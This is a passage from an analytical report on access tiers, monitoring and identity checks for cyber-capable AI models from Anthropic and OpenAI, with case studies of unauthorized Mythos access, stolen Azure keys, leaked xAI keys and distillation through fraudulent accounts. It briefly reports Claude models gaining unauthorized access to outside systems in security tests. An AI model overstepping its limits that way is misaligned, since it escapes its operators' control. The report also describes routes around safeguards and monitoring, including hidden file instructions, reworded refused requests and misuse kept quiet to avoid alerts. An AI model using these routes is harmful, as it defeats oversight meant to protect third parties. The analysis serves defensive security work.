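A customer can also benefit from Mythos without being able to send it a prompt. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how this works in Claude Security, a product for companies on its Enterprise plan. The customer selects a repository of its own code, Mythos scans it, and the customer gets back a list of flaws, each with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. The scan gives no access to Mythos anywhere else, so a customer that wants to work on a fix interactively uses the models it already has. Anthropic has been working with security companies to build Mythos into their products on the same principle.

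Anthropic argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when users can access a model directly and try to steer it toward harm, and that the risk is much lower when they receive only a patch or an alert.

This is persuasive for exploits. Someone who cannot write a prompt can't ask for an attack, reword a refused request or lead the model toward an attack in small steps. There is also no Mythos account to steal.

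The argument is weaker for findings. A list of flaws helps whoever maintains the code, but it would also help an attacker targeting a company that runs the same code. Even a patch shows where the flaw was. The safety of these outputs therefore depends partly on whose code it is, and anyone can have a copy of open-source software. Anthropic seems to have judged this risk acceptable, since a few weeks later it let every user of Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities.

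A product of this kind still takes in text from its users, because code is text. David C's warning about confusable deputies applies here because instructions hidden in a file might influence the model even though nobody can prompt it directly. Like Tymshare's compiler, the product has authority that its users lack, so security depends on keeping it to its task. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures in place to check this.

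Anthropic's rules for outside companies follow the same reasoning. A security firm may apply to use Mythos on a client's behalf if the firm's own staff review the results and the client never sees the model's raw output. By December, a firm could also apply to sell a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model, provided it retains data. Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

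### Who keeps the records and reads the alerts

A classifier that examines one request at a time will miss some misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives two examples: an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt, and espionage campaigns that become visible only across many requests. Since June 9, Anthropic has therefore required 30-day retention of prompts and answers for Mythos-class models, including Fable, on every platform that offers them.

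The rule mattered most to business customers with zero-retention agreements. To reassure them, Anthropic promised not to train on the data and to limit who could read it. By default, its staff can't open a conversation. A small group of reviewers can, through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty requires it to keep the data longer.

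Many companies in regulated industries still found the rule hard to accept, because other rules govern who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to replace the rule for these companies. Under the system described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to look at the records. But the customer can't opt out of monitoring. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that the customer must still store data that Anthropic's systems can check.

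The change could improve detection of stolen credentials. If a flag shows that the analyst's account was active at three in the morning, the hospital can ask the analyst about it, whereas a reviewer at Anthropic could only guess. The change helps less against a dishonest employee, whose colleagues or manager may be among the people reading the flags. If the whole organization is a front, its own members read the flags. Protection then depends entirely on vetting, because there is no longer an independent human reviewer who might catch a vetting mistake. When a campaign uses several customers' accounts, each customer's staff see only their own part, so the automated systems would have to find any connection.

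The arrangement also assumes that the customer has somebody to read the flags. A ten-person software firm probably doesn't have a department for such alerts, as a bank does. More than 100 companies, including the largest US banks, advised on the design. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these were big customers who had chosen to take part, so their views may not represent the whole market.

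In early December the new system was not yet generally available. Until it is, eligible customers may use Fable with zero retention, and organizations exempt from the retention rule may do the same in the Cyber Verification Program. By Anthropic's reasoning, misuse spread over many requests is harder to find in zero-retention traffic. Under the interim rules, the program is open on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells Claude, only to customers who are exempt from retention, because Bedrock doesn't support the human review of safety flags that the program normally requires.

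OpenAI has been trying to solve the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions while keeping OpenAI's zero-retention promise. OpenAI was testing it with early customers in August.

### The price of a shared model

Separate safeguards let Anthropic adjust each tier independently. It could cut biology fallbacks for the public in August without retraining the model or renegotiating what vetted users were allowed to do. It can also loosen the biology rules for a virologist and leave the cybersecurity rules unchanged. Most people also get a much stronger model than they would if Anthropic had withheld Mythos entirely.

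The drawback is that the model behind every tier has the restricted capabilities. The narrower models proposed for differential access would avoid this, but tiers that share a model differ only in their safeguards, and a user's entitlement determines which safeguards apply. If a reviewer approves an impostor, or an administrator adds the wrong person to a workspace, that person immediately gets the capabilities the safeguards were blocking. A classifier error usually exposes one answer, while a wrong entitlement keeps working, and the requests made under it look normal for the tier. Keeping a restricted model separate doesn't remove this risk, since unauthorized users reached Claude Mythos Preview in April, when it had no public counterpart.

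Anthropic has since reduced how much one mistake can expose. Somebody who wrongly receives Defense Access should still be unable to develop exploits or do advanced biology, and the two higher tiers have few seats. But these narrower limits again depend on classifiers, which now have a harder task. At launch, they had to recognize requests about cybersecurity. For Defense Access, they have to distinguish requests to confirm a flaw from requests to exploit it, and people may word both the same way.

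## OpenAI's Daybreak program: permissions by organization, project, user and request

In February 2026, security professionals could join OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber by passing an automated identity check, and OpenAI's models then blocked less of their work. OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak and has added several layers of permission. Before anyone can use its most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI must give two separate approvals, the customer's administrators must change settings, and whoever sends the request must ask for the looser safeguards. OpenAI also trains separate models for cybersecurity and limits who can use them, whereas Anthropic varies the safeguards around one model.

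### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Blue and Red

OpenAI began with a pilot in which teams that needed more permissive models could ask for an invitation. In April, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company opened the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. OpenAI did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and preferred objective criteria, such as proof of identity, which software could increasingly apply without a reviewer.

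OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the access levels differed in May. On its public setting, GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack, which defenders can use to check their repairs. It would not aim the attack at a live server, but GPT-5.5-Cyber would. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not much more capable.

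On August 10, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the separate software that screens cybersecurity requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI recommends Blue to most defenders for work such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which came out the same day.

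Defenders had been asking for this kind of access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many faced high refusal rates from the leading models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that Blue closed a gap exposed at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's own agents had broken into the platform, and responders could not use frontier models.

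OpenAI also measured how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its public safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Blue made almost no difference because it removed only the outer screening, and Sol's training still led it to refuse. For this kind of work, giving a company GPT-5.6-Cyber by mistake would therefore matter far more than giving it Blue. OpenAI measured only whether the models complied, so the figures don't show how well GPT-5.6-Cyber distinguishes a penetration tester from a criminal.

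By the end of November, OpenAI had added several newer models, and the tiers no longer treated all the general ones alike. In simplified form:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna** | Standard safeguards | Looser | Looser |
| **GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra** | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organization has Red approval | Looser |
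| **GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol** | Standard safeguards | Standard | Looser |
| **GPT-5.6 Cyber** | No access | No access | Looser |
| **GPT-6 Cyber** | No access | No access | Looser, with separate approval for the model |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, though a few have access to Red as an exception. Buying a subscription or signing a contract doesn't guarantee either tier. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That last factor calls for more judgment than the objective criteria OpenAI favored in April.

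### One analyst and GPT-6 Cyber

Suppose the company that makes the hospital's patient records software wants one of its analysts to look for exploitable flaws in it with GPT-6 Cyber. The analyst will send requests through the API. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* and its related help pages, the following has to happen:

1. OpenAI approves the company for Daybreak Red. One of the company's administrators submits the application, Persona, an identity verification firm, handles the business check, and OpenAI carries out its own review. An existing approval for Blue is not enough.
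2. OpenAI separately approves the company for GPT-6 Cyber. Red by itself gives access only to GPT-5.6 Cyber.
3. The company enforces single sign-on, so that its staff log in to OpenAI through the company's own login system. OpenAI requires this wherever a customer uses Red.
4. The company makes sure that its requests come from an internet address on an allowlist. OpenAI requires the list by default for GPT-6 Cyber on the API.
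5. An owner of the company's API organization, its top-level account, turns on Red for a particular project. Someone who owns only the project can't do this, and nobody can do it for the account's default project.
6. The analyst sends a request with a key from that project and names both GPT-6 Cyber and Red in it. Naming the tier doesn't switch the model, and naming the model doesn't grant access to it.

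If the project uses zero data retention, the company generally also has to set up an OpenAI arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

On the API, the permission belongs to the project, so a company that wants only one analyst to have access needs a project that nobody else uses. The analyst gets the permission by using that project's key. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, staff who log in through ChatGPT get the permission through their roles. The workspace owner turns Daybreak off in the default settings, which apply to everyone, and turns Red on for a role that only the analyst holds. The analyst then switches Daybreak on before making a request. People can also get roles through groups, so OpenAI tells owners to review group assignments as well as direct ones.

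The API and workspace settings are independent. If the analyst uses both routes, the company has to configure both, and it has to withdraw both when the analyst leaves.

With earlier models, the API used the highest Daybreak tier available when a request didn't specify one. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies standard safeguards unless the request specifies otherwise. This extends denial by default to individual requests and lets an analyst with Red access do most of the day's work under standard safeguards.

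### How one approval changes another

In most of the program, a company's approval sets the most access its users can have, and its administrators decide how much each user gets. Astra is an exception. If a company has approval only for Blue, its analysts use Astra with standard safeguards, but if it has approval for Red, an analyst with only Blue can get looser safeguards on Astra too. The table shows the results when the analyst has switched Daybreak on for the request.

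| Company's approval | Analyst's tier | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue** | Blue | Looser | Standard | Standard |
| **Red** | Blue | Looser | Looser | Standard |
| **Red** | Red | Looser | Looser | Looser |

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra follow the same rule as GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol follows the same rule as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The analyst has the same job, role and tier in the first two rows, and only OpenAI's assessment of the employer differs. One possible reason for the rule is that Red requires stronger verification and enforced single sign-on, which also protect the accounts of colleagues who have only Blue. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI's approval of the company again sets only the maximum access. Somebody at the company has to turn on Red for the analyst's role or project, so the company deliberately chooses who gets the looser safeguards.

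An access matrix for Daybreak therefore has to record more than "Blue" in the analyst's row. The safeguards that apply depend on the company's approval, the analyst's role or the project's setting, the model, the content of the request and the date. On November 21, Astra still had standard safeguards under Blue at every company, and OpenAI was working on a change. By November 30 the present rule was in place. Under the published rules, a Blue user at a company with Red approval could get looser safeguards on Astra even if the company had not changed its settings. An auditor who wants to know what an account could do on a given day needs OpenAI's rules from that day as well as the customer's settings.

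### Proving who is logging in

Individuals who apply for Blue also go through Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a check of a government identity document, further identity checks, and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. These checks link a real person to the account, but they can't show who uses it later.

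A passkey deals with that problem by replacing the password with a secret that a device uses to prove itself at login without revealing it. OpenAI announced in May that individuals with access to its most permissive models would need Advanced Account Security, a stricter login setting, from June. It then announced that every individual member would also need a passkey on a physical security key from September 1, and later gave existing members until October 1. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. The secret has to stay on the physical device, so a fake login page can't capture it and nobody can copy it to another computer.

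OpenAI checks that a member has the right kind of security key by verifying signed information that the key supplies about its model during registration. Advanced Account Security also disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. A member who loses every login method needs a saved recovery key and has to wait 48 hours to regain access. Support staff can't bypass this process, so an impostor can't talk them into resetting the account.

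Members who stop meeting the requirements lose access to Daybreak but can still use ChatGPT. If they lost access because of their account security, they have to verify their identity again, and OpenAI doesn't promise to readmit them.

The hardware rule applies to the individual route. In May, organizations could instead attest that their single sign-on included a phishing-resistant login method. OpenAI now requires single sign-on for Red, but the organization's own system still authenticates the analyst and passes the result to OpenAI. OpenAI can inspect an individual's key more directly than an organization's login system, although the organization may have access to stronger models.

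Verification can also fail. OpenAI has told some individual Blue users that it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It said the error was its own and asked them to reapply under the current requirements. The correction suggests that OpenAI no longer trusted the original checks, but its help page doesn't state the cause or the number of accounts affected. The stronger login rules would not have helped, because they protect an approved user's account from other people even if OpenAI approved that user by mistake.

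### What the customer promises

OpenAI's software can check which models a company may use, whether a key belongs to the right project and where a request comes from, but these facts don't establish that the server under test belongs to the company or that the user still needs access. OpenAI relies partly on a contract to cover those points. *Request Daybreak Access* says that the information OpenAI collects from applicants won't prevent all misuse and is one measure among several.

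The August version of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* requires the person who signs for a company to attest that they have authority to sign and that the application is accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry. The company must tell OpenAI about any material change to its answers. It may give access only to its own staff who need it, and only for authorized security work. It may not share its credentials with outsiders, and it needs OpenAI's written consent to share or sell anything the credentials give access to. It must immediately report any suspected improper use of the access, including by its own employees.

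OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. The customer is responsible for everything done with its approved credentials. If a use that breaks the terms harms somebody else, the customer has to cover OpenAI's resulting costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. The addendum exempts government bodies that can't legally accept this duty.

Unlimited liability gives an established company a strong reason to guard its keys, since one careless employee could cost it far more than its subscription. It means little to a front company with no assets. The contract also can't be enforced against a breach nobody notices. If an analyst tests a competitor's server, OpenAI finds out only if its monitoring catches the requests or somebody reports them. Lawyers at the analyst's company may hesitate to report it, because the report could help establish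 a debt with no limit. Failing to report would be a further breach, but it would have consequences only if discovered.

The ban on sharing has an approved exception. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner program through which security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco can use Blue or Red in their products and services. The partner keeps the access to the model and agrees with the client on what the partner may test. This resembles Anthropic's arrangement for outside security firms. OpenAI's program gives small companies some of the benefit without their own account, but OpenAI depends on the partner to check that the client owns the systems being tested.

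Customers can enforce some of their promises with technical limits. If the software company runs GPT-6 Cyber in an isolated network that contains only copies of its own product, the model can't reach a competitor's server, whatever the analyst asks. OpenAI recommends this kind of isolation and permissions that name the systems and actions in scope. Goller praises that advice but points out that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model", so the recommendation protects outsiders only if customers follow it.

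### Whose settings they are

The design follows least privilege more closely than OpenAI's earlier arrangements did. Approval alone does not loosen any restrictions, and a company can confine Daybreak to one project, whereas before it might have needed a separate API organization. As a result, there are fewer places where a wrong key works. The change is not yet complete. OpenAI notes that organization-wide access may continue for some customers while they migrate, and customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber can use it on the API until February 2027.

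Finer control also means more settings, and the customer controls most of them. OpenAI stores these settings, so it can check that Red is on only where it has approved it. But it can't tell from a role called "security research" whether the people in it do security research, so it has to trust the company's owners or ask them for evidence. Researchers have studied how often administrators of other systems get such settings right.

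Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara applies here too, so an auditor would have to list everyone who could grant access to GPT-6 Cyber. On the API, that means the organization's owners. In a ChatGPT workspace, owners manage the custom roles and administrators help manage members and groups, according to OpenAI's *Managing members, workspace roles, and seats in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. If the company assigns Daybreak roles through groups, the auditor would need to list both owners and administrators.

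OpenAI's troubleshooting page mostly covers access that people expected and didn't get, which fits Saltzer and Schroeder's point that missing permissions are easier to notice than excess ones. A refusal can still be hard to diagnose, since it may come from an old key, the wrong project or a safeguard working as intended. An analyst who moves to the marketing department may keep access they no longer need until somebody compares the saved settings with a current staff list.

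## The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

In April 2026, a small group without Anthropic's approval reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks. Anthropic was withholding the model from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. One member of the group apparently worked for a contractor that helped Anthropic evaluate its models, and so already had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's technology. The group did not have to fool anyone who reviewed applications.

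### From a leaked draft to a news report

The public first learned of Mythos by accident. On March 26, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in the system that held its website's content, where anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve them without logging in. Many were unused images, but one was a draft blog post about the new model. According to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published the same evening, the draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out a plan to give it to defenders first. Anthropic confirmed that some customers were already testing it.

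Anthropic blamed human error in configuring the system. The system made such an error easy because it published every uploaded file unless somebody marked it private, which is the opposite of denial by default. Anthropic secured the files only after Nolan's magazine, Fortune, pointed them out.

Anyone looking for unreleased models could learn from the files that an unusually strong one existed and that a few customers were already using it. The files did not give access to the model, and no public account links them to the unauthorized use in April.

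On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which broke the story on April 21, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had also gained access on the day of the announcement. They belonged to a Discord channel whose members look for unreleased AI models. On April 23, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited Bloomberg as reporting that the group still had access.

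### What Anthropic confirmed

Much of the story comes from one person who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, and Anthropic has confirmed only part of it.

| | Anthropic | Bloomberg's account |
|---|---|---|
| **Did outsiders use the model?** | It was investigating a report that they did | Yes, a handful of people |
| **For how long?** | Not confirmed | Regularly since April 7 |
| **By what route?** | A third-party vendor's environment | A contractor's access, plus a guess about the model's location |
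| **For what purpose?** | Not confirmed | Curiosity, and no cybersecurity work |
| **How far did it go?** | No evidence of access beyond the vendor's environment or of effects on its core systems | The group also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models |

The last row is not necessarily a contradiction, since a vendor that evaluates models might have several unreleased ones in the same environment.

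Besides hearing the source's account, Bloomberg saw documents and screenshots and watched the group demonstrate the model live. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos in April, but it doesn't show what the group had done with the model before. According to Futurism, the source claimed to have permission, through a company that did contract work for Anthropic, to use the technology for evaluating Anthropic's models. That position would give the source an obvious reason to describe the group's use as harmless.

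Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since. On April 22, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) noted that it was unclear which vendor was involved. Five weeks later, *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group* (Harris, 2026) still described the investigation as open. According to an automated summary of SecurityWeek's April 24 news brief, *In Other News*, Anthropic restricted access to the portal the group had used, but no fuller account confirms this or gives the date when the group lost access.

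Anthropic has said more about some later incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests, and describes changes to Anthropic's practices and a planned independent review with the evaluator METR. Three of those cases also started at a vendor, where a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet.

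### How access spreads through vendors

A contractor at one of Anthropic's suppliers seems to have helped the group get in, through legitimate access that reached further than Anthropic intended. The group also seems to have guessed where the model was from information about Anthropic's other models, which had come out in an earlier breach at Mercor, a separate supplier that makes training data for AI developers.

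It should not matter much if outsiders can guess a model's location. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, open design, holds that a system's security should depend on keys and passwords, which are easy to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how the system works. With complete mediation, the group could not have gained access just by knowing the right address. Either the contractor's entitlement covered Mythos when it should not have, or some route to the model lacked a proper check. It is not clear from public accounts which of these happened.

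The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor that held credentials. Delegated access creates such gaps because the developer approves an organization, which then lets in staff and contractors the developer never vetted. Suppose the hospital hires a consultancy for a month to test its patient records server, and the consultancy sends a freelancer. The hospital adds the freelancer to its cyber project so the work can start. Everyone involved has acted sensibly, but the developer doesn't know that this person is using its restricted model. It also won't know if the hospital forgets to remove the account when the month ends.

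In April the delegation apparently started with Anthropic itself, because the vendor was working for Anthropic. Such a vendor may never go through the access program. Its staff get access because the developer needs their help, so an auditor who checks only the list of approved customers would miss them.

Delegation also makes misuse harder to notice. Hart (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* that a reporter, not Anthropic, uncovered the access. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told Hart that Anthropic can log and track use of its models, so it should have been able to stop unauthorized use of such a limited release.

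Olejnik is right that a small release is easier to watch, but if a vendor's staff share a credential, the developer can't tell them apart in its logs. The content of the requests may not help either, because a company that evaluates models has good reason to ask for almost anything. That includes the "simple websites" that the group built, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.) The group also avoided cybersecurity tasks, partly so as not to alert Anthropic. To catch users like these, a developer would need a separate credential for each person at the vendor and a list of those people.

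### How many organizations had access

Press reports differ on the size of the release. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at 40 companies, Futurism at around forty organizations and Tech Brew at "40-plus". But Nolan's launch-day article, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026), described a set of named partners and roughly 40 more organizations. The Next Web lists the named partners, of which there are 12 including Anthropic and 11 without it. Adding those 11 to the roughly 40 others gives about 51 outside organizations.

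A later figure supports this total. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 150 organizations on June 2, bringing the total to about 200, so about 50 must have had access before. The reports that give 40 probably left out the named partners.

Fifty organizations can still include a great many people. Several of the partners are among the largest technology companies in the world, and Anthropic has not published how many of their employees could use the model. The count of fifty may also exclude the vendor through which the group gained access.

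### Whether a leak was inevitable

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access, and that each person added made the model more likely to reach somebody who shouldn't have it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far this reasoning goes. Suppose that 5,000 people have access and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking it, whether through carelessness, dishonesty or a stolen key. Suppose also that the leaks are independent, meaning that one person's leak makes nobody else's more or less likely. The chance that a given person does not leak is 0.9999, so the chance of at least one leak in a year is

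1 − 0.9999<sup>5,000</sup> ≈ 0.39, or about 39%.

The result changes greatly with the number of people and with how careful they are:

| People with access | Each leaks with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **500** | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| **5,000** | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| **50,000** | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Lindner is broadly right that people who are individually very reliable become a serious risk in large numbers. Limits on each organization don't prevent this by themselves. Anthropic now caps its most restricted Mythos tier at 25 users per organization, but 200 organizations at that cap would again give 5,000 people access.

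The claim that a leak was "bound to happen" is harder to justify, because the chance of a leak depends on how long access lasts and on a rate that nobody has measured. If each of 5,000 people had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8% over two months, roughly the time between the launch of Mythos Preview and that of its successor, and about 92% over five years. A developer that wants only a short head start for defenders can therefore tolerate a larger group than one that wants to restrict a capability permanently.

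The independence assumption is also doubtful. Colleagues share a login system and a security department, so one bad setting can expose all their accounts at once. If the average risk per person stays the same, this clustering makes leaks rarer but larger. In the extreme case, all the accounts at an organization leak together or not at all. If the 5,000 people are spread evenly across 50 organizations, the yearly chance of at least one leak then falls to about 0.5%, but each leak exposes 100 accounts.

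The number of approved companies also does not explain why the leak came so fast. If the chance of a leak is 39% over a year, it is only about 1 in 700 on the first day, when the Discord group reportedly got in. That timing suggests that there was a specific weakness and that people were already looking for one. Olejnik called the failure "entirely imaginable", and Hart notes that the Mercor breach was public before Anthropic released the model. A developer can look for this kind of weakness before launch. Approving ten companies instead of 50 would probably not have removed it, because the group got in through a vendor.

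### What the group could and could not keep

No one has reported harmful use of the model by the group, and Futurism concluded that the breach seemed to have caused no serious harm. That is reassuring about these users but much less so about anyone else who might have found the same route. Pia Hüsch, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Hart that the case illustrates how many people might be able to do this without sophisticated means. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too. Lindner offered no evidence, though a spy agency with access to Mythos would be unlikely to reveal it.

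The group's access was also less dangerous than having a copy of the model would have been. The group used Mythos through a service, and there is no sign that it obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore close that route and search whatever records it had for other intruders.

A developer must discover unauthorized access before cutting it off, which reportedly took at least two weeks in this case. According to The Next Web, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find serious vulnerabilities and had working exploits by morning. In two weeks, a group that wanted to attack somebody could have saved many such exploits and kept them after Anthropic cut off its access.

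## Leaked keys, stolen accounts and fraudulent sign-ups

The Discord group seems to have started with a contractor's legitimate access. Outsiders have also reached AI services with keys stolen from customers, keys that employees published by accident, and accounts opened under false names. In all these cases, the authorization layer can correctly look up what the account may do, but the person using the account is not who the developer thinks.

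### Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that resold access to Azure OpenAI, the cloud service through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models. The network got in with API keys that belonged to Microsoft's customers. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted and supplied it, often at several levels of service and price; and users. Many of the users made sexual images of celebrities.

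Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes Azure OpenAI as a "Limited Access service" whose customers had to meet eligibility criteria. Customers needed further approval to get full control over the content filters. This was an early form of tiered access, and anyone who held an eligible customer's key could skip the eligibility check. Microsoft does not specify whether any of the stolen keys came with loosened filters. The people using them worked hard to get around the filters, which suggests that many of the keys had the standard filters.

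In July 2024, Microsoft's incident team noticed someone using a customer's key to make sexualized images. The team revoked the key, but Microsoft later recounted that more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. On December 19 the company sued ten unnamed people, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, Microsoft lawyer Masada announced in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the company had cut off the group's access, strengthened its safeguards and obtained an order to seize a website the operation needed. In February Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These are allegations in a civil suit, not court findings.

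Microsoft alleges that the network made thousands of harmful images. It has not published the number of stolen keys, but says they came from multiple customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. According to one email to its lawyers, which Microsoft has not confirmed, a relay server linked to the network had more than 3,500 users.

The keys were strings of 52 random characters, so probably nobody guessed them. In May 2025 Microsoft said that customers had left them exposed on a public platform, though according to the complaint, the precise way the defendants obtained all of them is unknown. Microsoft had advised customers to replace keys regularly and keep track of who had them, or better, to switch to individual logins with assigned roles. But keys were the default on most Azure services, and customers who ignored the advice bore only part of the resulting harm, with much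 of the rest falling on the people in the images.

### The xAI keys

An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a key to the company's private models in code on GitHub, where programmers share their work, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported on May 1, 2025. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked keys, had alerted the employee on March 2, but the key still worked when it contacted xAI's security team on April 30. xAI told GitGuardian to report the problem through its bug bounty program, which handles outsiders' reports of flaws. The code was removed from GitHub within hours. KrebsOnSecurity does not report when the key was revoked.

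That one key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. Some were unreleased, and others appeared to have been trained on internal data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies.

On July 13 an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government body associated with Musk, published another xAI key. This one reached at least 52 models, the newest of them four days old. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant, emailed the employee, and the code soon disappeared. But the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its story. (That story also describes the first leaker as a government employee, which conflicts with the site's report in May.)

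Deleting the code does not revoke the key. Criminals run programs that search public code for keys, so somebody may have copied this one within minutes. In both cases, the first warning went to the person who had leaked the key. The July warning got the code removed, but the key still worked, and only someone with control over xAI's keys could revoke it.

Neither story describes misuse by outsiders, so there may have been no harm at all. The exposure was still large. A crude way to measure it is to multiply the number of models a key can reach by the number of days it works. The first key reached 60 models for at least 59 days after the warning, which makes 3,540 model-days. With a narrower key or a faster revocation, the figure would have been much lower:

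| | Key works for 59 days | Key works for one day |
|---|---|---|
| **Key reaches 60 models** | 3,540 | 60 |
| **Key reaches one model** | 59 | 1 |

Here, limiting the key to one model and revoking it within a day reduce the exposure almost equally. But revocation requires somebody to notice the leak and reach the right person, which took two months at xAI. Restricting what a key can access limits the damage as soon as the key leaks, even if nobody ever notices.

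The measure also gives equal weight to every model and every day. With a model like Mythos Preview, which could produce exploits overnight, even one model-day could be too many. A developer of such a model would want a leaked key to fail as soon as a stranger tries it.

Specialists accidentally leak credentials too. In May 2026 KrebsOnSecurity reported that a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had exposed credentials for several highly privileged government cloud accounts on GitHub.

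### Accounts under false names

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

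| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Some of the evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek** | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to particular researchers |
| **Moonshot AI** | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| **MiniMax** | Over 13 million | Request data, and timing that matched its public product plans |

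These figures add up to about 16.6 million exchanges, which fits Anthropic's total of more than 16 million. The average is only about 690 per account.

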